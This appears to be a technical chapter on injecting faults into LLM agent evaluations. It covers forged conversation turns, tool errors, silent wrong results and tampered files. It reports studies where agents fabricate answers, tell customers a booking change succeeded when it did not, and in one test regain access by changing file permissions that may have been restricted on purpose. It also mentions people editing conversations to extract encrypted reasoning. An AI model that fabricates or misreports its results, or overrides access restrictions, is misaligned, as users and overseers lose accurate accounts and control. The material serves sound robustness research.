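Someone who runs an open-weight model controls every word it receives, but someone using a hosted model can insert only what the provider's interface allows. Yang and colleagues could not run their experiment on OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because neither service gave users access to the model's thinking. Anthropic's current rules are stricter, and they affect several techniques differently.

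The simplest form of prefill is an unfinished final message. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for older models, describes how the user supplied the beginning of Claude's reply and Claude continued from the last word. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject such requests. Agno, a framework for building agents, now avoids the error by adding a user message at the end, according to its release notes, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). A prefill experiment run through Agno would no longer test what its designer intended, because the model would receive a finished statement followed by a new message instead of a sentence of its own to complete.

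A conversation may still contain complete earlier assistant messages and tool calls, as long as a user message or tool result follows them. According to *Preserved thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, these can include turns by another company's model. Such a turn is added to the end of the conversation as ordinary text and tool calls, and Claude's earlier thinking remains valid. A turn written by an experimenter has the same form, so a fabricated or forced booking for 15 May should still be possible.

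Hidden reasoning is much harder to fake than visible text. Claude's thinking reaches the user in encrypted blocks, which the user sends back with the next request. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes a signature that lets the service verify that Claude generated each block. An experimenter can write "The customer wants to fly on 15 May" in the visible text of a past turn, but cannot pass it off as a thinking block.

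Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that, for newer models, the service also checks whether anything before a thinking block (the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message) has changed. If someone has edited step 3 of a ten-step run, the thinking from steps 4 to 10 no longer matches its context. The request then fails unless the experimenter has chosen to have the service remove the affected blocks, in which case the model continues without them.

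For Opus 5.5, the check applies by default to accounts created since 31 August 2026, and older accounts can switch it on. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every account. Anthropic explains in a help-centre article, also called *Preserved thinking*, that it added the check because people had edited conversations to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning, which they could then use to train other models.

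Opus 5.5 also does not support forced tool calls, which require the model to use some tool or a particular one. An experimenter might have used them to make the reservation agent look up the booking at a fixed step. Anthropic recommends stating in the prompt when the tool applies, but in a recovery test that instruction could hint that something needs checking. Users also cannot turn off thinking on this model, so they cannot compare the same agent with and without it. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists the same limits on forced calls and thinking blocks for Fable 5.1.

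### Working within the limits

An open-weight model is the practical choice for inserting wrong reasoning in the strict sense, because the experimenter can write into the thinking itself and give any message any role. The experimenter should still inspect the final text that reaches the model. In the role experiment, Gemma-3 had no tool role, and its template dropped the supposed calculator result without warning. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that Gemma-3 ignored errors from tools, when the errors had never reached it.

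On a hosted model, the safest approach is to inject the fault during the run. The harness pauses when the agent calls a tool, then adds the altered result before the model responds. Everything before the existing thinking blocks stays the same, so the agent keeps its reasoning. This works for failed calls, false results, changed pages and new requests from the user. Changing the date in the agent's latest call from 14 May to 15 May is riskier, because the thinking just before the call may still contain the decision to book 14 May. An agent that notices the mismatch has evidence of the injection.

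If the experiment requires an edit further back, the agent has to continue without some of its earlier thinking blocks. The control run should then lose the same blocks, or the comparison will mix the effect of the error with the effect of the missing thinking. The service can also drop blocks without an error message. For instance, Opus 5.5 cannot use thinking from Fable models, and thinking from Fable 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. A second laboratory that replays a published run on Fable 5.2 would therefore start without the original agent's thinking. The service can report which blocks it has dropped, and experimenters should save that report with each run.

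## Tool calls that fail with an error

The simplest fault to inject during a run is an error message from a tool. The experimenter does not change the agent's history or reasoning. The agent makes a sensible call, such as asking the change tool to move the booking to 14 May, and receives an error instead of a result.

### How a wrapper returns an error

A wrapper intercepts each tool call, as the layer in Iannillo's tool does. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, describe one that adds faults to existing benchmarks. It handles each call as follows:

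1. If the experimenter has blocked this tool for the whole run, the wrapper returns an error and does not run the tool.
2. Otherwise, it checks whether the run has reached its limit on random faults.
3. If the limit allows another fault, it draws at random whether this call goes wrong, and in which way.
4. For a fault with an error message, it returns the message and does not run the tool.
5. If it has drawn no fault, it runs the tool and passes on the real result.

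The messages imitate those of ordinary web services:

| Fault | What the agent receives | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | "Error: request timed out after 30s" | Check whether the change went through, then try again |
| Rate limit | HTTP 429, too many requests | Wait, then repeat the call |
| Server error | HTTP 500, 502 or 503 | Repeat the call, after a check if it changes anything |
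| Permission error | HTTP 401 or 403 | Log in again, or report that access is missing |
| Changed schema | An unknown field, or a missing required field | Correct the arguments |

After a tool returns an injected error, its later behaviour has to match the error message. Bench2Robust's wrapper draws random faults afresh for each call, so an agent can get past a permission or schema error by repeating the same call, without any change to the login or the arguments. To test whether the reservation agent can repair a call, the wrapper would need to keep rejecting the old field name and accept the new one.

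When a tool call returns an error, the agent doesn't have to detect the fault, so the test isolates how it responds, whether by retrying, repairing the call, taking another route or stopping. Choosing a response can still be difficult. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model in the Bench2Robust tests, completed only 12.4% of tasks with a timeout and 6.2% with a server error, compared with 33.8% when a tool silently returned a wrong value. Chen and colleagues then expanded the prompt with recovery rules, a list of alternative tools and estimated chances of recovery. Success rose to 32.5% with timeouts and 31.2% with server errors, but fell to 29.2% with wrong values. The model apparently needed help choosing how to respond to errors it could see. The comparison between fault types is rough, however, because one run can contain several faults and some wrong values may not affect the task.

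### Three cases with different right answers

Retrying works only if the fault is temporary. If the fault is permanent, the agent needs another tool, such as a search by passenger name in place of a broken lookup by reservation number. If the tool for changing bookings stays broken and nothing can replace it, the agent should tell the customer that the booking is still on its original date, 12 May.

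Chen and colleagues assign each run to one of these cases in advance. Otherwise an agent that always retries looks robust whenever the error happens to disappear, and an agent that retries sensibly can fail through bad luck.

The second case requires tools that can replace each other. Chen and colleagues added five such tools for an online shop, including a product search by name as an alternative to lookup by product number, and a list of all a customer's orders as an alternative to looking up one order. The wrapper picks one tool from a pair and blocks it for the whole run. Qwen3-4B's success rate under faults was 31.9% with the extra tools and 20.1% without them, although the two conditions also differed in which tools the wrapper blocked.

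Faults lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten task sets, by up to 46.7 percentage points. These results combine signalled and silent faults, so they show that the models are fragile but not which of the three cases they handle badly. The scores exclude the third case, in which the task has become impossible, because the original benchmarks give no credit for stopping. Chen and colleagues used those runs only for training.

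### Permission errors and invented answers

An agent that cannot complete a task may report the problem or invent an answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) score these outcomes separately in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. Their testbed, RetryRealistic, gives agents real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. It has 30 tasks and nine fault types, and each fault starts at the first call that matches a chosen tool and argument. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, each retry has a 50% chance of success. The other six faults last for the rest of the run.

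Four models completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault, but in 118 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. A judge model compared each final answer with the true one and labelled it correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure. The table shows the results for five of the signalled faults, averaged over the models.

| Fault | Duration | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
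|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Temporary | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | Temporary | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Not found | Permanent | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Login required | Permanent | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | Permanent | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Agents recovered from a permanent "not found" error about as often as from a timeout, so duration alone does not explain the differences. How the testbed produces each fault probably matters more. The wrapper returns "not found" for the targeted call, but another tool may still be able to read the same data. For "permission denied", the testbed removes the file's access rights before the run, so the operating system refuses every tool that tries to read it.

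When a permission error comes from the real operating system, an agent can also recover by changing the file's permissions. Kaynar and colleagues prevented this in their main test. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after a permission error rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. A wrapper that just returned the words "permission denied" could not have tested this, because there would have been no permission to restore. Whether changing permissions should count as recovery depends on the task, since outside a test someone may have restricted the file on purpose.

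Models that recover from faults at similar rates can also differ in how often they fabricate answers. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave correct answers in 67.6% and 62.9% of all faulted runs, but DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 5.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%. A test that recorded only task success would have missed this difference.

Agents fabricated answers less often when the tool clearly reported a failure, but they still did so in some runs. Kaynar and colleagues kept the injection point fixed and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result and in 16.0% after an explicit denial. Telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value lowered fabrication after permission errors from about 15% to 6%. It did not help with partial results, which the agents had mostly taken for complete.

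Kaynar and colleagues also report that agents rarely fabricated when they retried often. On permanent faults, the fabrication rate was 20.7% in runs with at most one retry of a visibly failing call and 7.0% in runs with three or more. However, the first group includes runs with silent faults, which have no retries to count because the call never visibly fails. For permission and login errors alone, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. These results are therefore not evidence that retrying makes an agent more honest.

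### When the action succeeds but the reply is lost

In Bench2Robust, a call that times out never runs, so repeating it is always safe. After a real timeout, the agent can't tell whether the action happened. To reproduce this uncertainty, a wrapper can run the call, keep its effect, discard the reply and return a timeout. This fault is called a lost acknowledgement.

Suppose the reservation agent charges the customer a 40-dollar change fee and receives a timeout. Repeating the call would charge the customer twice if the first charge went through, and moving on would leave the fee unpaid if it didn't. The error text is the same in both cases, so the agent has to look up the customer's payments before deciding whether to retry. Moving the booking to 14 May a second time would do no harm, so that call is a poor test of this fault. A lost acknowledgement also differs from a message that wrongly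 reports a failed charge, because a timeout doesn't indicate whether the charge succeeded.

Services can protect against duplicates with an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request and reuses for every retry. The service carries out a request with a given key only once.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested how well such protections work in the software that carries out an agent's calls. Xu collected 96 model responses for 24 cases and replayed them under ten kinds of fault, with 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. A record at the target system, separate from the software's own log, showed which actions had taken place. The full version of the software gave each action a fixed identity, which the target used to reject repeats. After a fault, the software also queried the target to find out what had happened, a step called reconciliation. Three simpler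 versions had neither protection.

In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the simpler versions each duplicated 117 actions and the full version duplicated none. The first trials with lost replies were unusable because the test software had not recorded whether the reply was actually lost, so Xu added that record and ran a separate set. When the reply was lost or delayed after the action, each simpler version repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials on each platform, and the full version in none. The simpler versions avoided repeats only where the target checked the current state and blocked duplicate changes.

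Xu then switched off reconciliation but kept the fixed identities. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 Linux trials and all 99 Windows trials that produced a result, the software could not tell whether the action had happened. With reconciliation, it recovered every time. A recovery test should therefore score separately whether the software avoids a duplicate and whether it establishes the outcome. The trials with lost replies reuse only 12 cases, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of distinct cases would.

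Because Xu fixed the model responses in advance, the study does not show whether a model would check before retrying. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this with nine models that chose their own actions in simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets. The six strongest models, when told to carry out every action exactly once, duplicated 0.5% of the writes whose acknowledgement was lost. They usually looked up the result before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated 18%.

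The same check failed when the timed-out request was still in progress. The action took effect 90 seconds later, so an agent that checked before then found nothing and tried again. The strongest models created duplicates in 56% of such runs. When Li let every write accept an idempotency key, the duplicate rate for this fault fell from 61% to 9% across four models. The timeout message was the same as when checking worked, so an experimenter who reports only "timeout" omits whether the request was still in progress, which determines whether checking can work.

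Li also tested the automatic retries that many client libraries perform without informing the model. These retries cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the library had repeated the action before the model received an error. Automatic retries can also hide a temporary fault from the model, so an experimenter who wants to test the model's own response has to switch them off or inject the error after them.

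### How the wording changes recovery

An agent often learns of a signalled fault only from the error text. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, measured how much this text matters. They replayed tasks from a function-calling benchmark up to a chosen call, made the call fail and saved the state. Five OpenAI models then continued from that state after receiving one of six error texts. The 168 scenarios covered seven failure types, with 24 scenarios for each. Every combination of scenario, model and error text was run three times, for 15,120 runs in all. The table gives the average recovery rate for four of the failure types.

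| Error text | Expired login | Rate limit | Missing permission | Wrong unit in the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 59% | 0% | 83% |
| Cause only | 82% | 5% | 0% | 79% |
| Cause and a general next step | 84% | 6% | 28% | 82% |
| Cause and the exact call to make | 84% | 88% | 53% | 82% |
| Cause and a call to the wrong tool | 81% | 66% | 0% | 81% |
| Cause and a step the agent cannot take | 45% | 8% | 0% | 81% |

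When the mistake was in the agent's own call, the wording of the error message made little difference, because the agent could see what to correct. The wording mattered much more when the cause lay elsewhere. When a login had expired, adding an instruction to run a terminal command, which these agents could not do, lowered the recovery rate from 82% to 45%. The rate for GPT-5.5 fell from 76% to 58%, and the rate for the newer GPT-6 Astra fell from 75% to 6%. With the instruction added, GPT-6 Astra usually left the user to fix the login, although it had a login tool and used it in most runs when the message gave only the cause.

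Some of the low scores result from the rules of the test. After a rate-limit error, the test accepted an immediate repeat of the call, and the agents had no clock, so they could not wait. An agent that respected the limit and stopped was counted as a failure. This explains how the message "Operation failed." could produce a higher score than a message stating the true cause. After a missing-permission error, the only accepted repair was to log in again with the same details, which an agent could not have inferred from the cause alone.

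Unhelpful error messages are realistic. Xu and Wu examined 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. Of the messages about credential errors, 67 suggested a next step, which in 62 cases was to run a terminal command, change a setting or visit a web page. A test with carefully written errors may therefore overstate how well the same agent would recover in real use.

### Where the error appears

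The position of an error in the conversation also affects what the agent does. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, compared two positions. In one, the error stayed in the tool result. In the other, the software deleted the failed call and restated the error in a note at the end of the user's message. Each version came with or without a sentence telling the model what to do. The first study used 60 scenarios, each with a temporary error, an error the model could fix and one it could not. With four versions of each, this gave 720 conversations per model. Woo and colleagues fixed five predictions in advance and tested them on six open models:

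| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Moving the error to a note, without guidance, leads to more correct retries and repairs | Held in five of six models |
| Adding guidance to the tool result also does so | Held in five of six models |
| Position still matters when both versions include guidance | Held; the note was better in four models |
| No version reduces correct stopping by more than 10 points | Failed for the note without guidance, which reduced it by 19.7 points; held for the others |
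| The best version, the note with guidance, also improves whole conversations | Not supported; five models completed more tasks, but pointless repeated calls exceeded the limit set in advance |

The same model could behave very differently depending on where the error appeared. Without guidance, Qwen3-8B never repeated a call after a temporary error in the tool result, but always did when the error appeared in a note. Testing only one of these formats would have given a misleading measure of the model's ability to retry.

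Llama-3.1-8B made all the pointless extra calls. After an error it could not fix, it kept calling tools in all 60 conversations with the note, even when the text included "Do not call any tool again." When the failed call stayed in the history and a new user message followed it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 conversations.

A second study, with 13 models, therefore compared deleting the failed call with keeping it and adding the note in a new user message. As predicted, keeping the call was no worse overall. It raised the share of correct next actions by 3.9 percentage points in the smaller models and 5.3 in the larger ones, but almost all of the gain came from the Llama models. Woo and colleagues also predicted that keeping the call would do better in histories from real coding sessions. It did for Qwen3.6-27B, which chose a correct action 57.8% of the time when the call was kept and 45.6%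 when it was deleted, but not for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the only other model they tested on these histories.

A third study tested software that detected errors and added such notes automatically. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, the software raised success on signalled errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It had no measurable effect on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet.

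Moving an error into a user message also changes who appears to be speaking, which alone can affect a model's response. The guidance also gives the model the answer that a recovery test is meant to elicit. For temporary errors, the guidance included the statement that repeating the same call "is expected to succeed". This was safe in the first study because its tools only read data, but after a lost acknowledgement the same statement could lead the reservation agent to charge the customer twice.

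## Tool results that look correct but are wrong

Silent faults are harder for an agent to handle than signalled ones. The tool returns a normal-looking result with no error message, so the agent has to notice that something is wrong before it can choose a response. For example, a lookup tool might report that a customer is booked for 21 May when the database holds 12 May. The agent can catch this only by comparing the date with something else, such as the customer's message.

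### Kinds of silent fault

Most experiments use one of four kinds:

| Fault | In the reservation run | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The lookup tool returns a fare of 180 dollars instead of 240 | The payment record |
| Stale data | The search shows a seat on 14 May that someone else bought an hour ago | The time at which the tool saved the data |
| Partial result | The search returns 10 of 25 flights and does not mention the rest | A total count, or a second page of results |
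| False success message | The change tool returns "success", but the booking stays on 12 May | Looking up the booking again |

A wrapper around a tool can create a wrong, stale or partial result by running the tool and altering what it returns. To produce a false success message, the wrapper also has to block the write. A fuller design would include both true and false messages, each with the record changed and with it unchanged.

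Agents repeat plausible errors from their tools far more often than absurd ones. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer factual questions with web search, and rewrote the search results to contain a false answer. The models repeated the false answer in 68.0% of cases when it was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, and in 12.6% when it was an unrelated value, such as "11" for the chancellor's name.

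### How silent and signalled faults compare

*AgentCheck* compares the two on a common set of models. It records a clean run with every tool response, then runs the agent again and changes one response. When the agent repeats a call from the clean run, it receives the recorded response. Once it takes a different path, its new calls go to the live tools. The suite has ten scenarios for each of 12 fault types, and *AgentCheck* tests five setups on all of them: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1 mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash under two different harnesses.

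| Execution fault | Passed | Data-quality fault | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 43 of 50 | Stale data | 25 of 50 |
| Server error | 47 of 50 | Two tools contradict each other | 26 of 50 |
| Permission denied | 44 of 50 | Answer to a different question | 23 of 50 |
| Changed schema | 50 of 50 | Empty result with no error | 21 of 50 |

Together, the agents passed 92% of runs with an execution fault and 48% of runs with a data-quality fault. In one scenario, the user wanted the current population of India, and the injected result gave the 2011 census figure, with the year in a separate field. Three of the five setups presented the 2011 figure as current.

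Automatic retries helped only with the visible faults. They raised Llama's passes on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10, but its passes on stale data went from 4 to 3. The retry software repeats a call only after a visible failure, so a stale result never triggers it.

The gap between the two categories may partly reflect where their scenarios came from. The data-quality scenarios were written for the suite, whereas most of the execution scenarios were adapted from an earlier benchmark.

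*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared timeouts with silent faults by injecting them into the same 24 multi-step tasks. Six models completed 1,920 runs, with at most one fault in each. To create a silent fault, the wrapper changed a number in the tool result by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.6% of runs with a timeout and 58.8% of runs with a silent fault, although both typically occurred at the second step. They also reported a problem 26.8% of the time when the tool call had succeeded and the result was correct, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms.

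Telling the agent to check every result made no difference. In the two models Kraishan tested with this instruction, detection of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Checking the final database would not have revealed these misses. After a silent fault, the database matched the one from the same model's clean run in 60.4% of cases, while two clean runs matched each other in 63.3%. A wrong value that the agent only reads may change what it tells the user without changing any record, so a tester has to score the agent's answers as well as the database.

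The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Kraishan found that reasoning models flagged faults of all kinds at a rate 9.3 points lower than their ordinary counterparts did. But this measure leaves out faults that a model detected without mentioning them. Studies that scored the final answer found that reasoning helped. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the larger Qwen3 model repeated a plausible false search result 75.7% of the time without reasoning and 57.7% with it.

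Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested where in a single tool call disturbances do the most damage. They changed the tool descriptions, the user's request, the tool's output or the runtime feedback, each at three levels of severity. The tools were 16 local programs with fixed outputs, and seven models produced 15,456 results:

| What the researchers changed | Average success |
|---|---|
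| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| The user's request | 77.3% |
| Runtime feedback, such as a timeout | 68.8% |
| The tool's output | 45.5% |

Every model did worst when the tool's output was changed. The hardest variant removed fields or evidence from the result, and the models succeeded on 14.2% of those cases.

These figures measure belief in false data only indirectly. Some of the output changes only renamed or reordered fields, and a model had to give the original answer to succeed, so it got no credit for reporting that evidence was missing. Zheng and colleagues had a person judge 60 of the cases with missing evidence. The person could recover at least part of the answer from the altered result in all the mild cases but in only 35% of the severe ones, so in most of the severe cases a model could fail without overlooking anything.

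### When is the agent to blame?

Test labels can make a reasonable answer look dishonest. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, the judge labelled the outcome a fabrication in 38.3% of the runs with a partial result. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true total was $48,750. It had correctly added up the half of the rows that the tool returned, so it had invented nothing. Adding a second model to check the agent's answers against the tool outputs lowered the rate only to 32.1%, because such totals do follow from the outputs.

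Whether the agent should have noticed the error depends on what else it could see. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, the rate for partial results rose to 52%. This suggests at least some of the partial results contained a clue.

To assign blame for wrong answers, Yang and colleagues separately count the cases in which a model answers correctly without a tool but switches to a false answer after the tool returns it. Of the cases models answered correctly without a tool, they switched in 56.4% with web search and 33.5% with a program that ran calculations. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered search results.

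This standard works for public facts and arithmetic, but not for the reservation agent, which has to look up a customer's booking. Even for public facts, a model may be right to use a new search result over what it learned in training if the answer could have changed since then.

In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) judge an agent by the evidence visible during the run. They count a fault as adopted if the agent treats the false value, or something derived from it, as true in a message or an action. To claim that the agent did so despite evidence to the contrary, the tester must show that this evidence was valid and reached the agent before it first used the affected fact.

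### What counts as counterevidence

If the reservation agent looks up the booking after a false success message, the result is valid counterevidence only if it meets five conditions:

- **Authority.** The source is at least as authoritative as the tool that returned the false result. The airline's own record qualifies, but an old email from the customer does not.
- **Entity.** The evidence concerns the same booking.
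- **Scope.** It concerns the same state or request. A lookup from before the change also shows 12 May, but it cannot show that the change failed.
- **Independence.** The injection has not altered the source to agree with the false result.
- **Sufficiency.** Together with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools, the evidence is enough to contradict the false result. A record that shows only "booking active" is not enough, because it omits the date.

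If the evidence comes from several observations together, it counts as having arrived when the last one does. Information that only the tester has, such as the contents of the database, does not count until a tool returns it to the agent.

He and colleagues define the order of events with four times:

- T_F is when the agent receives the false result.
- T_E is when the counterevidence becomes complete. If it never does, T_E = ∞.
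- T_S is when the agent first uses the affected fact, whether correctly, cautiously or wrongly.
- T_U is when the agent first relies on the false version.

If the agent writes "The tool reports a successful change, but I will check", it has used the fact without relying on it, so T_S comes before T_U. T_S and T_U coincided in nearly all runs where the agent adopted a fault.

A case enters the benchmark only if the agent could have obtained the evidence in time. Formally, there must be at least one way of continuing the faulted run, using only the agent's own tools, permissions and information, in which

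T_E < T_S < ∞.

The researchers demonstrate such a continuation for every case, which shows that a timely check was possible. Each agent decides for itself whether to make one, so the evidence in a run can arrive before first use (T_E < T_S), after first use (T_S < T_E < ∞), or not at all (T_E = ∞).

Two reservation runs can contain the same fault and the same false claim but differ in their evidence:

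| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The change tool returns "success", but the booking stays on 12 May | The change tool returns "success", but the booking stays on 12 May |
| 2 | The agent tells the customer that the flight is now on 14 May | The agent looks up the booking and sees 12 May |
| 3 | The agent looks up the booking and sees 12 May | The agent tells the customer that the flight is now on 14 May |
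| Evidence | After first use | Before first use |

In Run A, the agent trusted a success message that nothing had yet contradicted, though it may have been careless not to check. In Run B, the agent ignored contrary evidence. A test that records only the false claim would score both runs the same.

### What the agents did

He and colleagues built 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults, from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. They tested DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each only on tasks that it had first solved without a fault. This gave 1,191 faulted runs, including repeats. The main results use one run for each case and model:

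| Fault | Counterevidence | Runs that adopted the fault | Of these, runs with evidence before first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight moved to an earlier date | The outbound date in the same result | 149 of 149 | 149 |
| Wrong type of payment | The payment identifier in the same result | 89 of 150 | 89 |
| Wrong option for an item in an order | The shop's product record, once matched to the item | 47 of 58 | 15 |
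| False success message for a flight change | A later lookup of the reservation | 101 of 141 | 17 |

The return-date fault gives the clearest evidence of agents failing to notice a contradiction, because every agent used the false date even though the conflicting dates were in the same result.

Agents adopted the false message in 72% of runs with the false-success fault, usually without having seen evidence against it. Of the 101 runs where this happened, the agent received counterevidence before first using the message in 17, only afterwards in 27, and never in 57. Every case allowed a timely check, so the agents in the last two groups could have looked up the reservation first. They failed to check, rather than disregarding what a check revealed.

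How often an agent checked varied greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before first use in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it in 30 runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra usually saw it too late. Both adopted the fault every time. Across the benchmark, the condition also changed between runs of the same case by the same model in 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs. A tester therefore has to establish the order of events in each run rather than assign one condition to a whole case.

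Agents checked their changes much less often when the interface didn't remind them to. Four of the models ran 115 false-success cases with and without a cue to re-read the reservation. Removing the cue reduced the number of runs with a later lookup from 61 to 18, and the number with evidence before first use from 54 to 0. Adoption rose from 76 to all 115. A tool that reminds agents to confirm each change can therefore make them look much more careful than they would be without the reminder.

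In another comparison, the researchers changed the reservation record to agree with the false success message. Agents then adopted the false message in all 56 runs, up from 47 of 56. This suggests that the agents that had avoided the fault did so because the record contradicted it.

In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent found the evidence late, it no longer endorsed the false claim at the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent made the claim despite having seen the evidence, it still endorsed the claim at the end. He and colleagues therefore separate preventing an error, revising a false statement and repairing its effects. If the reservation agent admits that the flight is still on 12 May, it has revised its statement, but the customer still has no seat on 14 May.

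Establishing the order of events takes a lot of work. Three people reviewed a sample of 120 runs to validate the benchmark's labels. The best general method for diagnosing transcripts found the exact step of first reliance in only about half of the runs where the agent adopted a fault.

### When agents check the wrong thing

An agent that runs a lookup before reporting success may not have seen valid evidence that the task failed. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested agents on a live storage service that immediately accepts a request to copy a file to another site but delivers the file later. Without any injected fault, the file failed to reach its destination within 30 seconds in 23 of 56 runs, and the agent reported success in 21 of those.

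In 20 of the 21, the agent had looked at the service first:

| What the agent had checked | Runs |
|---|---|
| The destination, which held nothing | 6 |
| The status of the copying job, which showed that the service had accepted it | 5 |
| The destination, where the file arrived after the deadline | 5 |
| The total size of the folder, which it mistook for the size of the file | 4 |
| Nothing | 1 |

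Under He and colleagues' standard, an accepted job and a folder's total size are not sufficient evidence, because neither shows that the file is missing. An empty destination is stronger evidence, but an agent that checks too early may be seeing a copy still in progress. The late arrivals are hardly the agent's fault, since the original prompt did not give the deadline. When Orzechowski and colleagues added the exact destination, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking to the prompt, the number of failed runs fell from 23 to 8 out of 56.

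### Faults that leave no evidence

Many real faults provide no counterevidence, so a benchmark that requires it may miss the cases that do the most harm.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, found many such faults in commercial data services. One people-search service used the code "vp" for vice presidents. A query for "vice_president" returned zero results and no error, so the agent could not tell whether nobody matched or the service had failed to understand the term. The researchers sent altered queries to services from 27 companies. When the list of valid terms existed only in a written description, 44 of 61 invalid queries failed silently. When the list was in a form that software could check, all 111 produced an error. (The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach these services.)

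Li and colleagues then gave ordinary search tasks to 12 models. In 94 runs, the agent ended with zero results. It tried another search term in 11 of these runs, but none worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, it told the user that no such people or records existed. They write that when an agent receives such a result, "the model has done nothing wrong". That seems right about the failed search, but an agent can still be at fault for presenting an unexplained zero as a fact.

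Some faults that appear to leave no evidence can still be exposed with extra queries. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found silent faults in 11 of 15 public research services, which often ignored a misspelled filter and returned too many results. The response itself looks correct. But if N(A) is the number of results that meet condition A, a working service must satisfy

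N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

Suppose 300 flights serve a route, and the agent queries a service for the number that cost less than 200 dollars. A second query, for the number that cost 200 dollars or more, should bring the total to 300. If the service ignores the price filter, both queries return 300 and the total is 600.

Evidence of this kind did not by itself make agents stop. In tests with seven open models, agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of faulted runs. A warning that the check had failed lowered this only to 70.1%. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the rate fell to 18.2%. Many agents had apparently assumed they had to give a number, so they may have seemed to ignore the evidence partly because of the instructions. Withholding the suspect count from the agents reduced wrong answers to 1.7%, mostly because they then gave no count.

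Claiming that an agent spread a false result is different from claiming that it failed to notice a contradiction. He and colleagues restrict only the second claim to runs with timely counterevidence. A tester who wants to know how often bad data will reach customers can inject a fault that leaves no evidence and count all the wrong answers, including those the agent could not have avoided.

The two claims also need different denominators. The false-success fault spread in 101 of 141 runs (72%). The per-model figures show that the agent saw the unchanged reservation before first use in 57 of the 141 runs. It adopted the fault in 17 of those 57 (30%) and in all 84 of the others. The 30% is not a reliable estimate of how agents in general treat counterevidence, because the agents chose whether to check and nearly all of the 57 runs came from two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek Flash.

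## Corrupting files, repositories and system state

An experimenter can also leave every tool working correctly and damage what the tools operate on. Suppose a coding agent maintains the airline's booking software and has to waive the 40-dollar change fee for customers who change a flight within 24 hours of booking. After the agent reads the file that sets the fee and starts work, the experimenter changes 40 to 60 in that file.

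This kind of fault changes only the environment state eₖ. The transcript still accurately records what the agent did and saw, but the file no longer matches it. Recovery depends on inspecting the file again, because the agent has made no mistake and no tool has returned a false result.

| Damage | In the booking software | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Edited file | The change fee goes from 40 to 60 dollars | Reading the file, or a test that checks the fee |
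| Deleted file | The module that reads dates disappears | An import error when the program starts |
| Reverted commit | An earlier bug fix disappears | The version history, or the return of the bug |
| Broken dependency | An old date library replaces the current one | An error, or dates in a different format |
| Altered note | A stored note names the wrong branch for releases | The repository's settings |
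| Killed process | The local test database stops | A refused connection |
| Full disk | The agent cannot save its work | An error about missing space |

A stopped database or a full disk is a signalled fault, and an edited fee is a silent one.

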